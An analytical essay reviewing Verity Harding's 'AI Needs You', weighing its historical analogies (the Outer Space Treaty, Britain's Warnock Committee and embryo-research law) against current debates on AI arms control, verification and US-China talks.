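# Verity Harding's "AI Needs You" and its historical lessons for AI governance

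## The book, its author and its argument from history

*AI Needs You: How We Can Change AI's Future and Save Our Own*, published in March 2024, is a book about the politics of artificial intelligence by Verity Harding, a British specialist in technology policy. Harding argues that democratic politics steered the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, at least for a time, and concludes that citizens and governments can steer AI too. She also rejects the comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, which her publisher, Princeton University Press, treats as the dominant story about the technology.

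### Harding's career

Harding read history at Oxford and came to AI through politics. Until 2013 she was a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister, to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister. She worked on digital privacy, national security and human rights, according to *Why AI Needs You*, from Pembroke College, Oxford.

That account leaves out the roughly three years she spent at Google itself between Clegg's office and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. By the end of June 2013, ACOBA (2013), the committee that vets the jobs ministers and advisers take after government, had approved her move to Google UK as public policy manager, subject to conditions. She later headed Google's security policy in Europe. WSB, a speakers' agency, dates her appointment as DeepMind's first global head of public policy to 2016. DeepMind set up an ethics research unit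 in October 2017, and *AI for everyone*, the page for an episode of a company series, names her as its co-lead.

Harding began researching "historical approaches to governing emerging technologies" at Cambridge while on secondment from DeepMind, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, so she was still with the company when she started the work behind the book. She now directs the university's AI & Geopolitics Project. She also advises chief executives on AI strategy through her own consultancy, according to Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*.

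### Thesis and structure

Harding's argument starts from the claim that all technology is political. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her short summary of the book, she argues that inventions come out of particular societies, whose politics and culture decide which researchers get money and how the public receives and regulates the results. If that holds for AI, she reasons, everyone who takes part in politics has some influence on how AI turns out.

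She had held the first half of this view for years. She and her colleague Sean Legassick wrote that "technology is not value neutral" in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), the post announcing the ethics unit. They held mainly technologists responsible for the effects of their work, but the book gives that duty to the public and its governments.

Politics could shape a technology thoroughly and still leave ordinary citizens with no say, for instance if a few companies did most of the lobbying. Harding therefore needs cases in which public purposes won, and she draws them from history.

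*AI Needs You* (Harding, 2024) begins with an introduction, "Shadow Self", on how AI reproduces the faults of the people who make it and of the data they feed it. AI "is not human", Harding writes, "but it is us". Reviewers picked up the episode of a lawyer who took her young daughter to a concert in New York in 2022. The venue turned the lawyer away after facial recognition matched her to a lawsuit against its owner.

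Four historical chapters follow:

- "Peace and War" runs from the Cold War rivalry in space to the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars national claims to territory in space and nuclear weapons in orbit.
- "Science and Scrutiny" covers IVF and the Warnock Committee, the British inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock that reported in 1984. (Harding calls it the Warnock Commission.)
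- "Purpose and Profit" takes the internet up to the attacks of 11 September 2001, including the birth of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names and addresses.
- "Trust and Terror" takes the internet from there through Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 and the rise of businesses that live off personal data.

The conclusion draws the lessons together and calls on the United States to lead. It ends with Martin Luther King's 1964 remark that people had learned to fly like birds and swim like fish but had not learned to live together as brothers (Parry, 2024, *AI Needs You by Verity Harding*).

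Harding sets four aims for AI: it should be peaceful in intent, accept limits, put purpose before profit, and rest on public trust. Each aim is in effect the lesson of one of the four historical chapters, in the same order, and the last comes from a story that went badly. The aims are standards for judging policies, but they leave room for disagreement. Two governments could both endorse "peaceful intent" and still disagree about whether a particular autonomous weapon meets it.

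The 2025 paperback adds a preface by Harding. Otherwise, the contents list in Perlego's *AI Needs You* (2025) has the same chapters in the same order as the hardback.

### How an argument by historical analogy works

A historical analogy here means an argument that what worked for an earlier technology will work for a new one because the two are alike in the ways that made it work. AI and IVF both caused alarm in the newspapers, but that similarity supports the argument only if the alarm helped Britain arrive at good rules for IVF.

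Four questions bring this out:

1. What problem did the earlier arrangement solve?
2. By what means did it solve it: a treaty, a statute with a licensing authority, a private body that engineers run?
3. Under what conditions did those means work? The number of parties may have mattered, or how easily they could spot cheating, or how much time they had.
4. Does AI meet those conditions?

The analogy can still hold if the answer to the last question is "no", because governments can sometimes create a missing condition, but someone has to explain how they would do it.

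Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, shows what such a test looks like. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reviews Harding's book alongside two others, and along the way he examines the proposal for an AI agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear control, he points out, deals with a well-defined set of techniques and with specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world, and bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide. He expects weaponised AI to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, so the conditions that inspectors relied on would be missing. (He may overstate this. Training a leading model takes data centres that are costly and conspicuous, although running a copy of a finished model can be cheap and discreet.)

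Harding's own cases face the same test, but how strict it should be depends on what she uses them to show. Much of the time she claims only that something is possible. In her summary, she concludes from the Outer Space Treaty that compromise "was still possible" in substance even while nuclear war threatened, and one real case is enough to refute the claim that rivals can never agree on rules for a new technology. At other times she offers something closer to a recipe, as when she suggests ICANN as a possible model for governing AI internationally. The objections to her examples matter most here, because a recipe needs the conditions to match.

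Her choice of cases also raises a difficulty. Another book in Chesterman's review, Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, describes failed campaigns between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Harding begins after the Second World War, a cut-off Chesterman finds "somewhat arbitrary", and bases her hopes mainly on successes. A reader who sees only successes cannot tell which of their conditions made the difference, because the failures may have shared them. This criticism applies only in part, because her chapter on the internet after 2001 describes a failure, and the United States handled IVF very differently from Britain, which gives her one comparison.

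### Reception

Most reviewers liked the book, but several doubted its optimism. Gaby Hinsliff in the Guardian called it "timely and fascinating" and agreed with Harding that AI does not have to end in catastrophe. John Thornhill of the Financial Times called her "bilingual in politics and tech". Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, welcomed the book as an evidence-based alternative to "doomerism and blind optimism".

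These judgments all appear on Princeton University Press's page of extracts, which leaves out the reviewers' reservations. One endorsement is from Clegg, Harding's former boss, who was by then president of global affairs at Meta. The page also quotes Sue Halpern, who called the book "eminently readable" in The New York Review of Books, but the extract stops just before she writes that Harding suggests, "perhaps a bit too hopefully", that AI need not become a geopolitical contest that somebody must win. An anonymous critic in Kirkus Reviews found the arguments "compelling and engaging" and thought Harding was probably right that the United States must start the process. In a sentence the publisher's page also omits, the same critic could not see how global talks would happen when Russia would discuss nothing and China wanted to dominate the field.

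Reviewers disagree over whether the history supports the principle. Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, takes the cases as examples of many different parties building a consensus, and recommends them to teachers of business ethics. Mike Williams, a canon who reviewed the book for Exeter Cathedral, accepts in *Book Review* that people and their governments should set the bounds for AI, but finds the examples "unconvincing", chiefly because companies are driving AI and states are struggling to keep up. His position is coherent, because democratic control of AI could be justified even if nobody had managed it with IVF, although that history matters a good deal more to whether we should expect it to succeed.

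### Objections to the book as a whole

Chesterman asks who the "you" of the title is. Harding draws nearly all her material from the United States and Britain, and when she writes "we" she often means what she calls "leading AI democracies", which leaves out most of the world. Chesterman cites a United Nations report which found that the rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of the most prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. Many people in those states worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it.

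Harding answers that democracies can "set an example for the world" by ruling out certain uses of AI at home. This works better for uses such as domestic surveillance, where a country can act alone, than for weapons. A state that did not help write the rules also has little reason to regard them as its own.

Chesterman also sees a "great man of history" theme in the book, even though it calls for mass participation. The space chapter focuses on Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, the IVF chapter on Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and much of the internet story on Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee. Library Journal's brief notice of *AI Needs You* noted the same emphasis on individuals but did not object to it. Harding lists "powerful political leadership" among her first lessons.

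Harding's best defence is that people who are neither leaders nor crowds do much of the work in her stories. She calls the book a "love letter" to the unglamorous business of making policy in a democracy, and she praises "normal people in meeting rooms" for their part in creating the internet's institutions. But those people were largely engineers and officials, so her cases are good evidence for the value of patient committees and weaker evidence that a reader with no official position can change the outcome.

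Ruth Aylett makes a related point from the left in her review for the socialist daily Morning Star. She finds the case studies instructive and worth reading, but says that Harding's "we" is "very much official society" and that the book doesn't mention the labour movement as an engine of democratic involvement. However, Mike Scialom's review on the news platform Nordot reports that Harding advises readers to join a union, write to their elected representatives and talk to school officials, so the book does mention unions as something an individual might join.

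Aylett rightly notes that Harding leaves out unions as a force in the history. The third book in Chesterman's essay, *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that workers in early industrial societies had to organise before they got a fair share of the gains from new machines. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI in scripts. Harding's cases lack ordinary people with a means of making companies listen, which organised labour would have given her.

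Scialom complains that the book spends too much time on history and too little on the future. He writes that the background takes up most of the book, and that he would have given it nine out of ten had its title promised an account of how AI got to where it is. He finds nothing on taxing the technology companies or on the electricity AI consumes, and no meaningful plan for government oversight. He attributes these gaps to the manners of Silicon Valley, which he thinks Harding still follows after a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

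Scialom is too hard on Harding over one proposal, a crackdown on AI-enabled surveillance. He dismisses it because she admits elsewhere that such surveillance is legal in most countries, but that is surely the reason to legislate. Her other proposals include limits on autonomous weapons and an international body for AI modelled on ICANN. She mostly doesn't explain who would enforce them against a company or state that refused to comply, and Halpern notes that a body like ICANN would not have a government's powers.

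Chesterman argues that this matters so much for a book addressed to "you" because users of AI have an interest in restraining it but almost no leverage, while the companies that do have leverage have no interest in limiting their own profits. He thinks users can gain some influence by organising, as in the privacy campaigns that moved markets "at least modestly". In the January 2026 version of the essay, *Silicon Sovereigns*, he also suggests that Harding could have picked better precedents. He names the limits on weapons of mass destruction as a precedent for control, since the weapons have mostly stayed unused and in the hands of states, and public utilities such as water and the electricity grid as a precedent for widely shared benefit. The weapons precedent would have taken Harding back to the comparison with the bomb.

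## The space race and the Outer Space Treaty

Harding rejects comparing AI to the atomic bomb, yet her first case is partly about the bomb. The space race grew out of the effort to build long-range missiles and led to a treaty on where states may put nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost ten years to agree on it.

### From Sputnik to the treaty

In early 1957, the United States proposed international checks on tests of space objects. That August, Western governments added an inspection system for space to a plan for partial disarmament. The Soviet Union accepted neither proposal, since it was about to take the lead and had little reason to let inspectors in. It was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, which became the first artificial satellite that October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles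 Governing the Activities of States*, an official history with the treaty's full text.

President Eisenhower put American space exploration under a civilian agency, NASA, in 1958. In September 1960 he asked the UN General Assembly to extend to space the principles of the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent. According to a summary of Harding's book on the website Aibrary, however, he wanted "freedom of space" partly so that American spy satellites could fly over Soviet territory.

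The Soviet Union would agree to keep space peaceful only if the United States gave up the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. Western governments refused because they thought this would upset the military balance, and the deadlock lasted until 1963.

President Kennedy is an awkward hero for a story about cooperation, since he sent Americans to the Moon chiefly to beat the Soviets. But in August 1963 his government signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Soviets then dropped their demand about bases. On 19 September their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly he wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. At the same session, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, which never took place. His ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the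 United States did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction in space. On 17 October the Assembly unanimously called on all states not to do so, and in December it adopted a second resolution with broader legal principles.

EBSCO's *Outer Space Treaty Takes Effect* attributes the Soviet change of mind to propaganda concerns, as Moscow was losing the contest for world opinion and needed initiatives of its own. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments the year before.

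President Johnson's administration turned the resolutions into a treaty. On 16 June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space. By December the negotiators had settled the last disputes over access to facilities, reporting, and the use of military staff and equipment in exploration. The three governments opened the treaty for signature on 27 January 1967, the US Senate approved it unanimously in April, and it came into force that October. The People's Republic of China did not join until December 1983.

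### What the treaty bans, and how anyone would know

Under Article IV, states may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. They must also use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", without bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres. Article II bars states from claiming territory there.

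The treaty still allows some weapons in space. *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, points out that a nuclear missile that passes through space on its way to a city doesn't break the treaty. On the usual reading, a conventional weapon in orbit doesn't either, because the "peaceful purposes" rule in Article IV covers only celestial bodies. Some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful use as a ban on all weapons in space, but the text only weakly supports that reading.

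The superpowers therefore kept the missiles they could destroy each other with, and gave up a kind of deployment that the United States said it didn't want anyway. The treaty was still worth having, because a ban is much easier to agree on before anyone has built the weapon, and this one has held. But the rivals gave up little by signing it, which makes it weaker evidence for Harding's argument about what rivals will agree to.

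The treaty provides little verification. Article XII lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but gives no such right for objects in orbit. Under Article XI, governments agree to report their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each government to judge what is feasible. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* lists no compliance measures. The United States had accepted the October 1963 resolution on the same terms because it believed its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

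The test ban left out underground nuclear tests because the two sides could not reliably detect them from their own territory and could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and inspectors could double as spies.

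Governments have since struggled to tighten the rules for space. A UN working group on threats to space systems met in 2022 and 2023 but could not agree on even a procedural report, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Outer Space*. The General Assembly has set up another group for 2025 to 2028.

### Harding's lesson and autonomous weapons

Harding argues that political leadership can produce cooperation even between enemies. She credits Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with weighing national defence against what she calls "greater ideals of international cooperation". The record supports her in part, since American governments kept making proposals through years of refusals and gave way on the treaty's scope at a crucial point. But the breakthrough came when Moscow changed its position. A president today could show all the leadership Harding asks for and still wait years for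 Beijing to change its own.

Harding applies the lesson of the Outer Space Treaty to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. She argues that if the treaty could succeed at the height of the Cold War, a ban on these weapons can too. Campaigners want to outlaw them as states have outlawed biological and chemical weapons, but the United States, Britain and others resist, as Ruth Aylett notes in her Morning Star review.

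Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Their group of experts had a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty in force bans the weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. Russia voted against, whereas both superpowers had backed the 1963 resolution on orbital weapons.

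AI weapons are also harder to ban. Nobody had stationed a bomb in orbit in 1963, whereas armies are already putting AI into their drones. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees compelling evidence from Ukraine that AI makes drones more lethal, so a ban would require armies to give up something useful in the middle of wars. And the difference between a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which radar can't detect. A narrower rule, for instance against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, would come closer to the 1967 bargain, because governments have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves.

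### Companies, blank sheets and two failures

Aylett doubts the comparison mainly because only two powers could reach space in the 1960s, and both were relatively stable. Williams objects that companies are driving AI, and figures in Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* support this. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government gave to all non-defence academic research in AI.

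Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. This helps Harding's argument more than her critics allow, because governments could agree to do the same for AI developers. Governments also have more power over these companies than Williams suggests. In June 2026, the Trump administration in effect forced the AI company Anthropic to take its newest model off the market. But no government can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, because anyone can copy it.

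Chesterman also objects when Harding calls AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". He argues that neither was ever blank. He is right about space, since the treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and applied the UN Charter to outer space. But I doubt this weakens Harding's argument much, because negotiators who can adapt an existing model have an easier job than those who start from nothing.

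Waqar Zaidi's history describes two failures that are a more serious problem for Harding. Between the wars, many British and American internationalists wanted to transfer military aviation from national governments to an international air force. In 1933 *The Economist* called the case for international control of aviation "overwhelming". During the negotiations over the United Nations, the idea shrank to a promise, in Article 43 of the Charter, that members would agree to make forces available to the Security Council. According to Chesterman, no member has concluded such an agreement. After 1945 the campaign to put atomic energy under international control also failed, and only a more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power survived.

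The Outer Space Treaty required very little compared with these plans. It created no international force or agency, and no state had to hand over its rockets. Governments promised only to refrain from certain activities. This suggests a narrower lesson than Harding's: rivals may agree to forgo a use of a technology while refusing to share control of it. A specific ban on some uses of AI fits this pattern better than an international body with power over the leading laboratories.

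### The arms-race framing and its critics

Since the book came out, Harding has turned to what she sees as the main obstacle to cooperation, the framing of AI development as an arms race between the United States and China that one side must win. In June 2026, her Cambridge project published an anthology on the subject, Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, with contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. In her own essay, she calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and offers the space race as a better analogy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that because nobody knows where the finish line is, leaders who believe in the race can only keep running and avoid helping anyone else.

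The White House draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it says that America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes and criticises this passage. The Pentagon takes the idea so much for granted that a January 2026 memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about replacing software components, as Singh (2026) notes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*.

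The space race fits poorly with Harding's theory that the language of racing does damage. Few rivalries have been talked about as a race more than this one, which had a finish line on the Moon and a president who wanted to get there first. Yet the rivals signed a treaty two and a half years before the landing. Either the language of racing does less damage than she thinks, or it did less in that case because the prize was fairly harmless. The second explanation seems better to me. The treaty banned territorial claims and nuclear weapons in orbit but let the race to the Moon go on. With AI, the rivals are competing for the capability that makes the technology dangerous.

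Harding does not deny that states compete. In Khalili (2026), *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, an interview for WIRED, she traces the idea of an AI arms race to two groups: people who sincerely believed that democracies should control a dangerous technology, and opponents of regulation who found China a useful bogeyman. She says the AI laboratories are complicit too, because the story makes them look indispensable. There is evidence for some of this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Still, people who benefit from talk of a rivalry can be right that it exists. When WIRED asked whether fierce competition and safe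 development were likely to go together, Harding said only that they could, and that talk of a race didn't help.

Harding proposes a coalition of middle powers, perhaps Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, that would pool their strengths instead of aligning with a superpower. An essay on economics from the anthology, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), supports her by arguing that people mistake companies' fight for market share for a contest between nations. But the Outer Space Treaty rested on a bargain between the two superpowers.

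Her colleague Aleksei Turobov thinks cooperation is already happening elsewhere. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the African Union, NATO and the G20. He expected fragmentation but found that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including data protection and accountability for algorithms, even where their methods differed. On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve systems beforehand. This is good evidence that governments share concerns, but weaker evidence of restraint, because a government can endorse all these priorities without giving up any capability it wants.

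In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue against restraint by treaty. They think China wants an agreement because it is behind, and that the United States would lose its lead because American companies would obey the rules and Chinese companies would not. They add that nobody could verify compliance, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (By their own account, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section that contains this point.) They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

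Dodge and Hochberg's point about dual use is strong, and it defeats most bans on particular uses of AI by civilian companies. Their wider claim about verification is weaker. They say that inspectors can't monitor computing power, but their own policy requires officials to track chips worldwide, including those already sold. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that a treaty could oblige operators to keep records of large training runs. He doesn't think this would be easy, because records that reassure a rival may also reveal secrets. On cheating, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the poor Soviet record on arms control, but they leave out the Outer Space Treaty, which the Soviets had little to gain by breaking.

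Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that the race is real. He sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Yet he wants détente and arms control because China is behind, which is much the same reason Dodge and Hochberg oppose them. He argues that China has cause to fear an American attack and should want limits now, whereas the Soviets put off arms limitation until they had caught up. Ferguson proposes that the United States and China stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software in the spring of 2026. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months, which leaves little time to negotiate.

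The dispute depends largely on how much a lead in AI is worth. Daley makes a modest proposal that each side declare its largest training runs in advance, with no cap on what it builds. He thinks even this is plausible only while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If Washington comes to believe that a few months' advantage could become permanent, it will have as little reason to accept monitors as Moscow had in 1957.

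### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in September and November 2026. Their September meeting came amid what *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) called "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety". Axios reported that month that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after the meeting. After the November talks in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written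 statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The current situation somewhat resembles 1963. In June of that year, before they agreed on any limits, Washington and Moscow set up an emergency hotline, and the new incident channel does a similar job. In both cases, the leaders started with declarations that nobody could enforce. Harding can fairly point out that the two governments are still talking two months after a summit that could have ended their discussions.

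But Gromyko and Stevenson had both spoken about weapons of mass destruction in space, and within a month the General Assembly had put their position into a text that every member accepted. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and even Bessent's version leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only write the rules in advance. The closest parallel to the space resolutions is probably from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was specific and required neither government to give up anything it wanted, although neither can check that the other complies.

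The talks of 2026 also have less time. The superpowers took three years and three months to move from the resolution of October 1963 to a signed treaty, and throughout that period the weapons they were discussing existed only as plans. At the same pace, a treaty begun in Shenzhen would be ready in February 2030, and the negotiators would have to keep rewriting it to cover systems that didn't exist when they started.

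## IVF and the early internet as models of rule-making

In Harding's next two cases, governments could act without a rival superpower's agreement. Britain regulated embryo research through an Act of Parliament and a licensing authority, and the United States handed the internet's address system to a non-profit company in California.

### From Louise Brown to the 1990 Act

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham to Louise, the first child conceived through IVF. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe had fertilised an egg in a laboratory and placed the embryo in her womb. IVF often failed. Doctors wanted to improve it by studying the spare embryos it produced, but no British law covered such research. The government set up an inquiry under Mary Warnock in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament.

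Warnock was a moral philosopher with almost no education in biology. *Infertility*, a chapter of a biography of Warnock (Graham, 2021), describes how she ran the committee. She refused to work with a Catholic psychiatrist whom officials had proposed, because he gave her "the creeps", but she accepted a Catholic neurologist, John Marshall, who became a leading dissenter. The committee received about 400 submissions, which were so repetitive that Warnock struggled to stay awake while reading them. One member, David Davies, sought opinions himself at Women's Institutes and among teenagers on youth training schemes.

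The committee recommended that IVF continue under licence and that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to fourteen days. A new authority, with a lay chair and a lay majority, would regulate both. Marshall and two social workers opposed all research on embryos. Four more members opposed creating embryos specifically for research, so seven of the sixteen rejected that practice.

Warnock, the report's main author, later said the committee had also been wrong about surrogacy. She came to a meeting waving a newspaper story about women who bore children for others, and pushed the majority towards criminal penalties for professionals who arranged surrogacy. Within months of the report, she had begun to think the two dissenters were right. By then there was a public outcry, and in 1985 Parliament rushed through a ban on commercial surrogacy, the first part of the report to become law.

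The rest of the report nearly came to nothing. Bishops and senior lawyers attacked it in the House of Lords in October 1984. Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to outlaw embryo research, and in February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. Powell had the votes but, as a backbencher, very little parliamentary time, and his opponents used it up with procedural delays. With a few more hours, he might well have secured a ban in the case Harding uses as a model of patient consensus.

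The scare changed how scientists behaved. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that applied Warnock's rules before they were law. Researchers, patients and sympathetic MPs started a campaign called Progress. Ministers did not introduce a bill until November 1989. In the Lords, John Habgood, the Archbishop of York and a trained biologist, argued that an embryo's moral value grows as it develops. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991.

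This history supports Harding's call for public participation, the "you" of her title, better than the committee's work alone does. The submissions to the committee seem to have mattered less than the patients and scientists who organised after February 1985, when they had something to lose.

### Why fourteen days

The committee considered a limit in November 1983. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist and the member Warnock relied on for the science, had written a paper called "Where to draw the line". At about fourteen days, a human embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. McLaren argued that before then an embryo could not conceivably feel pain. Until about that point, an embryo can also split into twins, so it isn't yet clearly one individual.

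The committee set the limit in days rather than by the appearance of the primitive streak because people could argue about whether an embryo had reached a given stage. An inspector can check a count of days from the laboratory's records. Warnock wanted an "unequivocal limit", according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*. The 1990 Act uses both measures: it forbids keeping an embryo after the streak appears, and treats the streak as present by the end of fourteen days at the latest.

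The geneticist David Galton objected that it was ridiculous to make criminals of scientists who studied sixteen-day embryos. Warnock replied that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary too, and that people accept it because they agree a limit is needed somewhere.

A time limit on embryo research is no use if nobody can check whether scientists follow it. A small number of licensed laboratories do this research, and their embryos come with consent forms from the people who provided the eggs and sperm. Breaking the limit can mean up to ten years in prison. Embryologists also build their careers on published results, and publishing work on a three-week-old embryo would reveal that the scientist had broken the law.

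Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Warnock asked whether it would be wrong to enforce a ban even on a practice that was wrong. Her example was artificial insemination with donor sperm, which needs so little skill that police enforcing a ban would have to rely on neighbours informing on each other. The same distinction works quite well for AI. Officials could license the data centres that train leading models, as they license embryo laboratories, but policing downloaded models would be more like policing insemination at home.

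The limit also barely restricted researchers for decades. When Warnock reported, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days, so the fourteen-day rule, like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, prohibited something nobody could yet do. That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days and stopped. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on going further. In November 2024 the HFEA agreed to recommend a new limit of 28 days, which Parliament would have to approve. Supporters hope to study a poorly understood period when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

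In 1989, peers warned that the fourteen-day limit would start a slippery slope, and Warnock told them that the new authority would allow no change without careful thought. The authority now wants to double the limit. Her opponents can call that vindication, but the process has been close to what she promised, since the proposal took 34 years and the authority is making it in public.

Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, pose a harder problem. They increasingly resemble real embryos, but no egg is fertilised, so there is no day from which to start counting.

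### Harding's lesson, and what an AI limit would measure

Of all her cases, Harding finds the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s most similar to today's worries about AI. People feared corporate influence, an unknown future and a change in "what it means to be human". She concludes that a lay-led inquiry and a clear limit can win the public's trust and let research go ahead. In a Lords debate in January 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one speaker also looked to this history, calling the Warnock report a "brilliant" British answer to a "different but similar problem".

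Harding calls the British law "the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century". Chesterman thinks she "over-eggs it somewhat", and the dates support him. An American advisory board proposed a fourteen-day limit in 1979, and the Australian state of Victoria passed a law on IVF in 1984, six years before Britain. But the law professor Emma Cave describes the report as a "pioneering regulatory model" that has held up over time. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a later review of the Act found its foundations sound but the Act and the HFEA struggling to keep up with technology. Parliament responded with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which kept the fourteen-day limit.

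Britain added a statute and a regulator, and the comparison with America suggests that they mattered. The American board's proposal led to no law. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, while private clinics work under little federal regulation. In 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under a state law on wrongful death, and several clinics stopped treating patients. Aylett, in the Morning Star, credits Warnock with removing IVF as a "political punchbag" in Britain, and writes that Republicans are trying to ban it in the United States. The claim about Republicans goes too far, because Alabama's Republican legislature passed a law to protect the clinics within weeks. The Warnock Committee also doesn't deserve all the credit for Britain's calm, because abortion divides American parties far more than British ones,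 and probably would have done so without any committee.

The most serious objection in *Silicon Sovereigns* is that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, helping people have a child, which makes it easier to debate and set limits on other uses. AI has no single purpose. A Warnock-style inquiry could still work for a narrower subject, such as AI companions for children, where the public can picture both the benefit and the harm.

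The committee also had McLaren, who ran a publicly funded research unit and had no company to protect. Her independence mattered because a panel of lay members is only as good as the expert it trusts. An inquiry into AI would have trouble finding someone similarly independent. According to Chesterman, about 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago.

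The stakes also differ. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, Warnock asked in *The Regulation of Technology* whether some research is too dangerous to pursue. Her committee had mostly not had to face that question in setting its limit, since a scientist who kept an embryo for sixteen days would outrage many people but endanger no one outside the laboratory. A regulator can safely discover that kind of breach after it happens, but it may be too late to act once a model has helped people make biological weapons.

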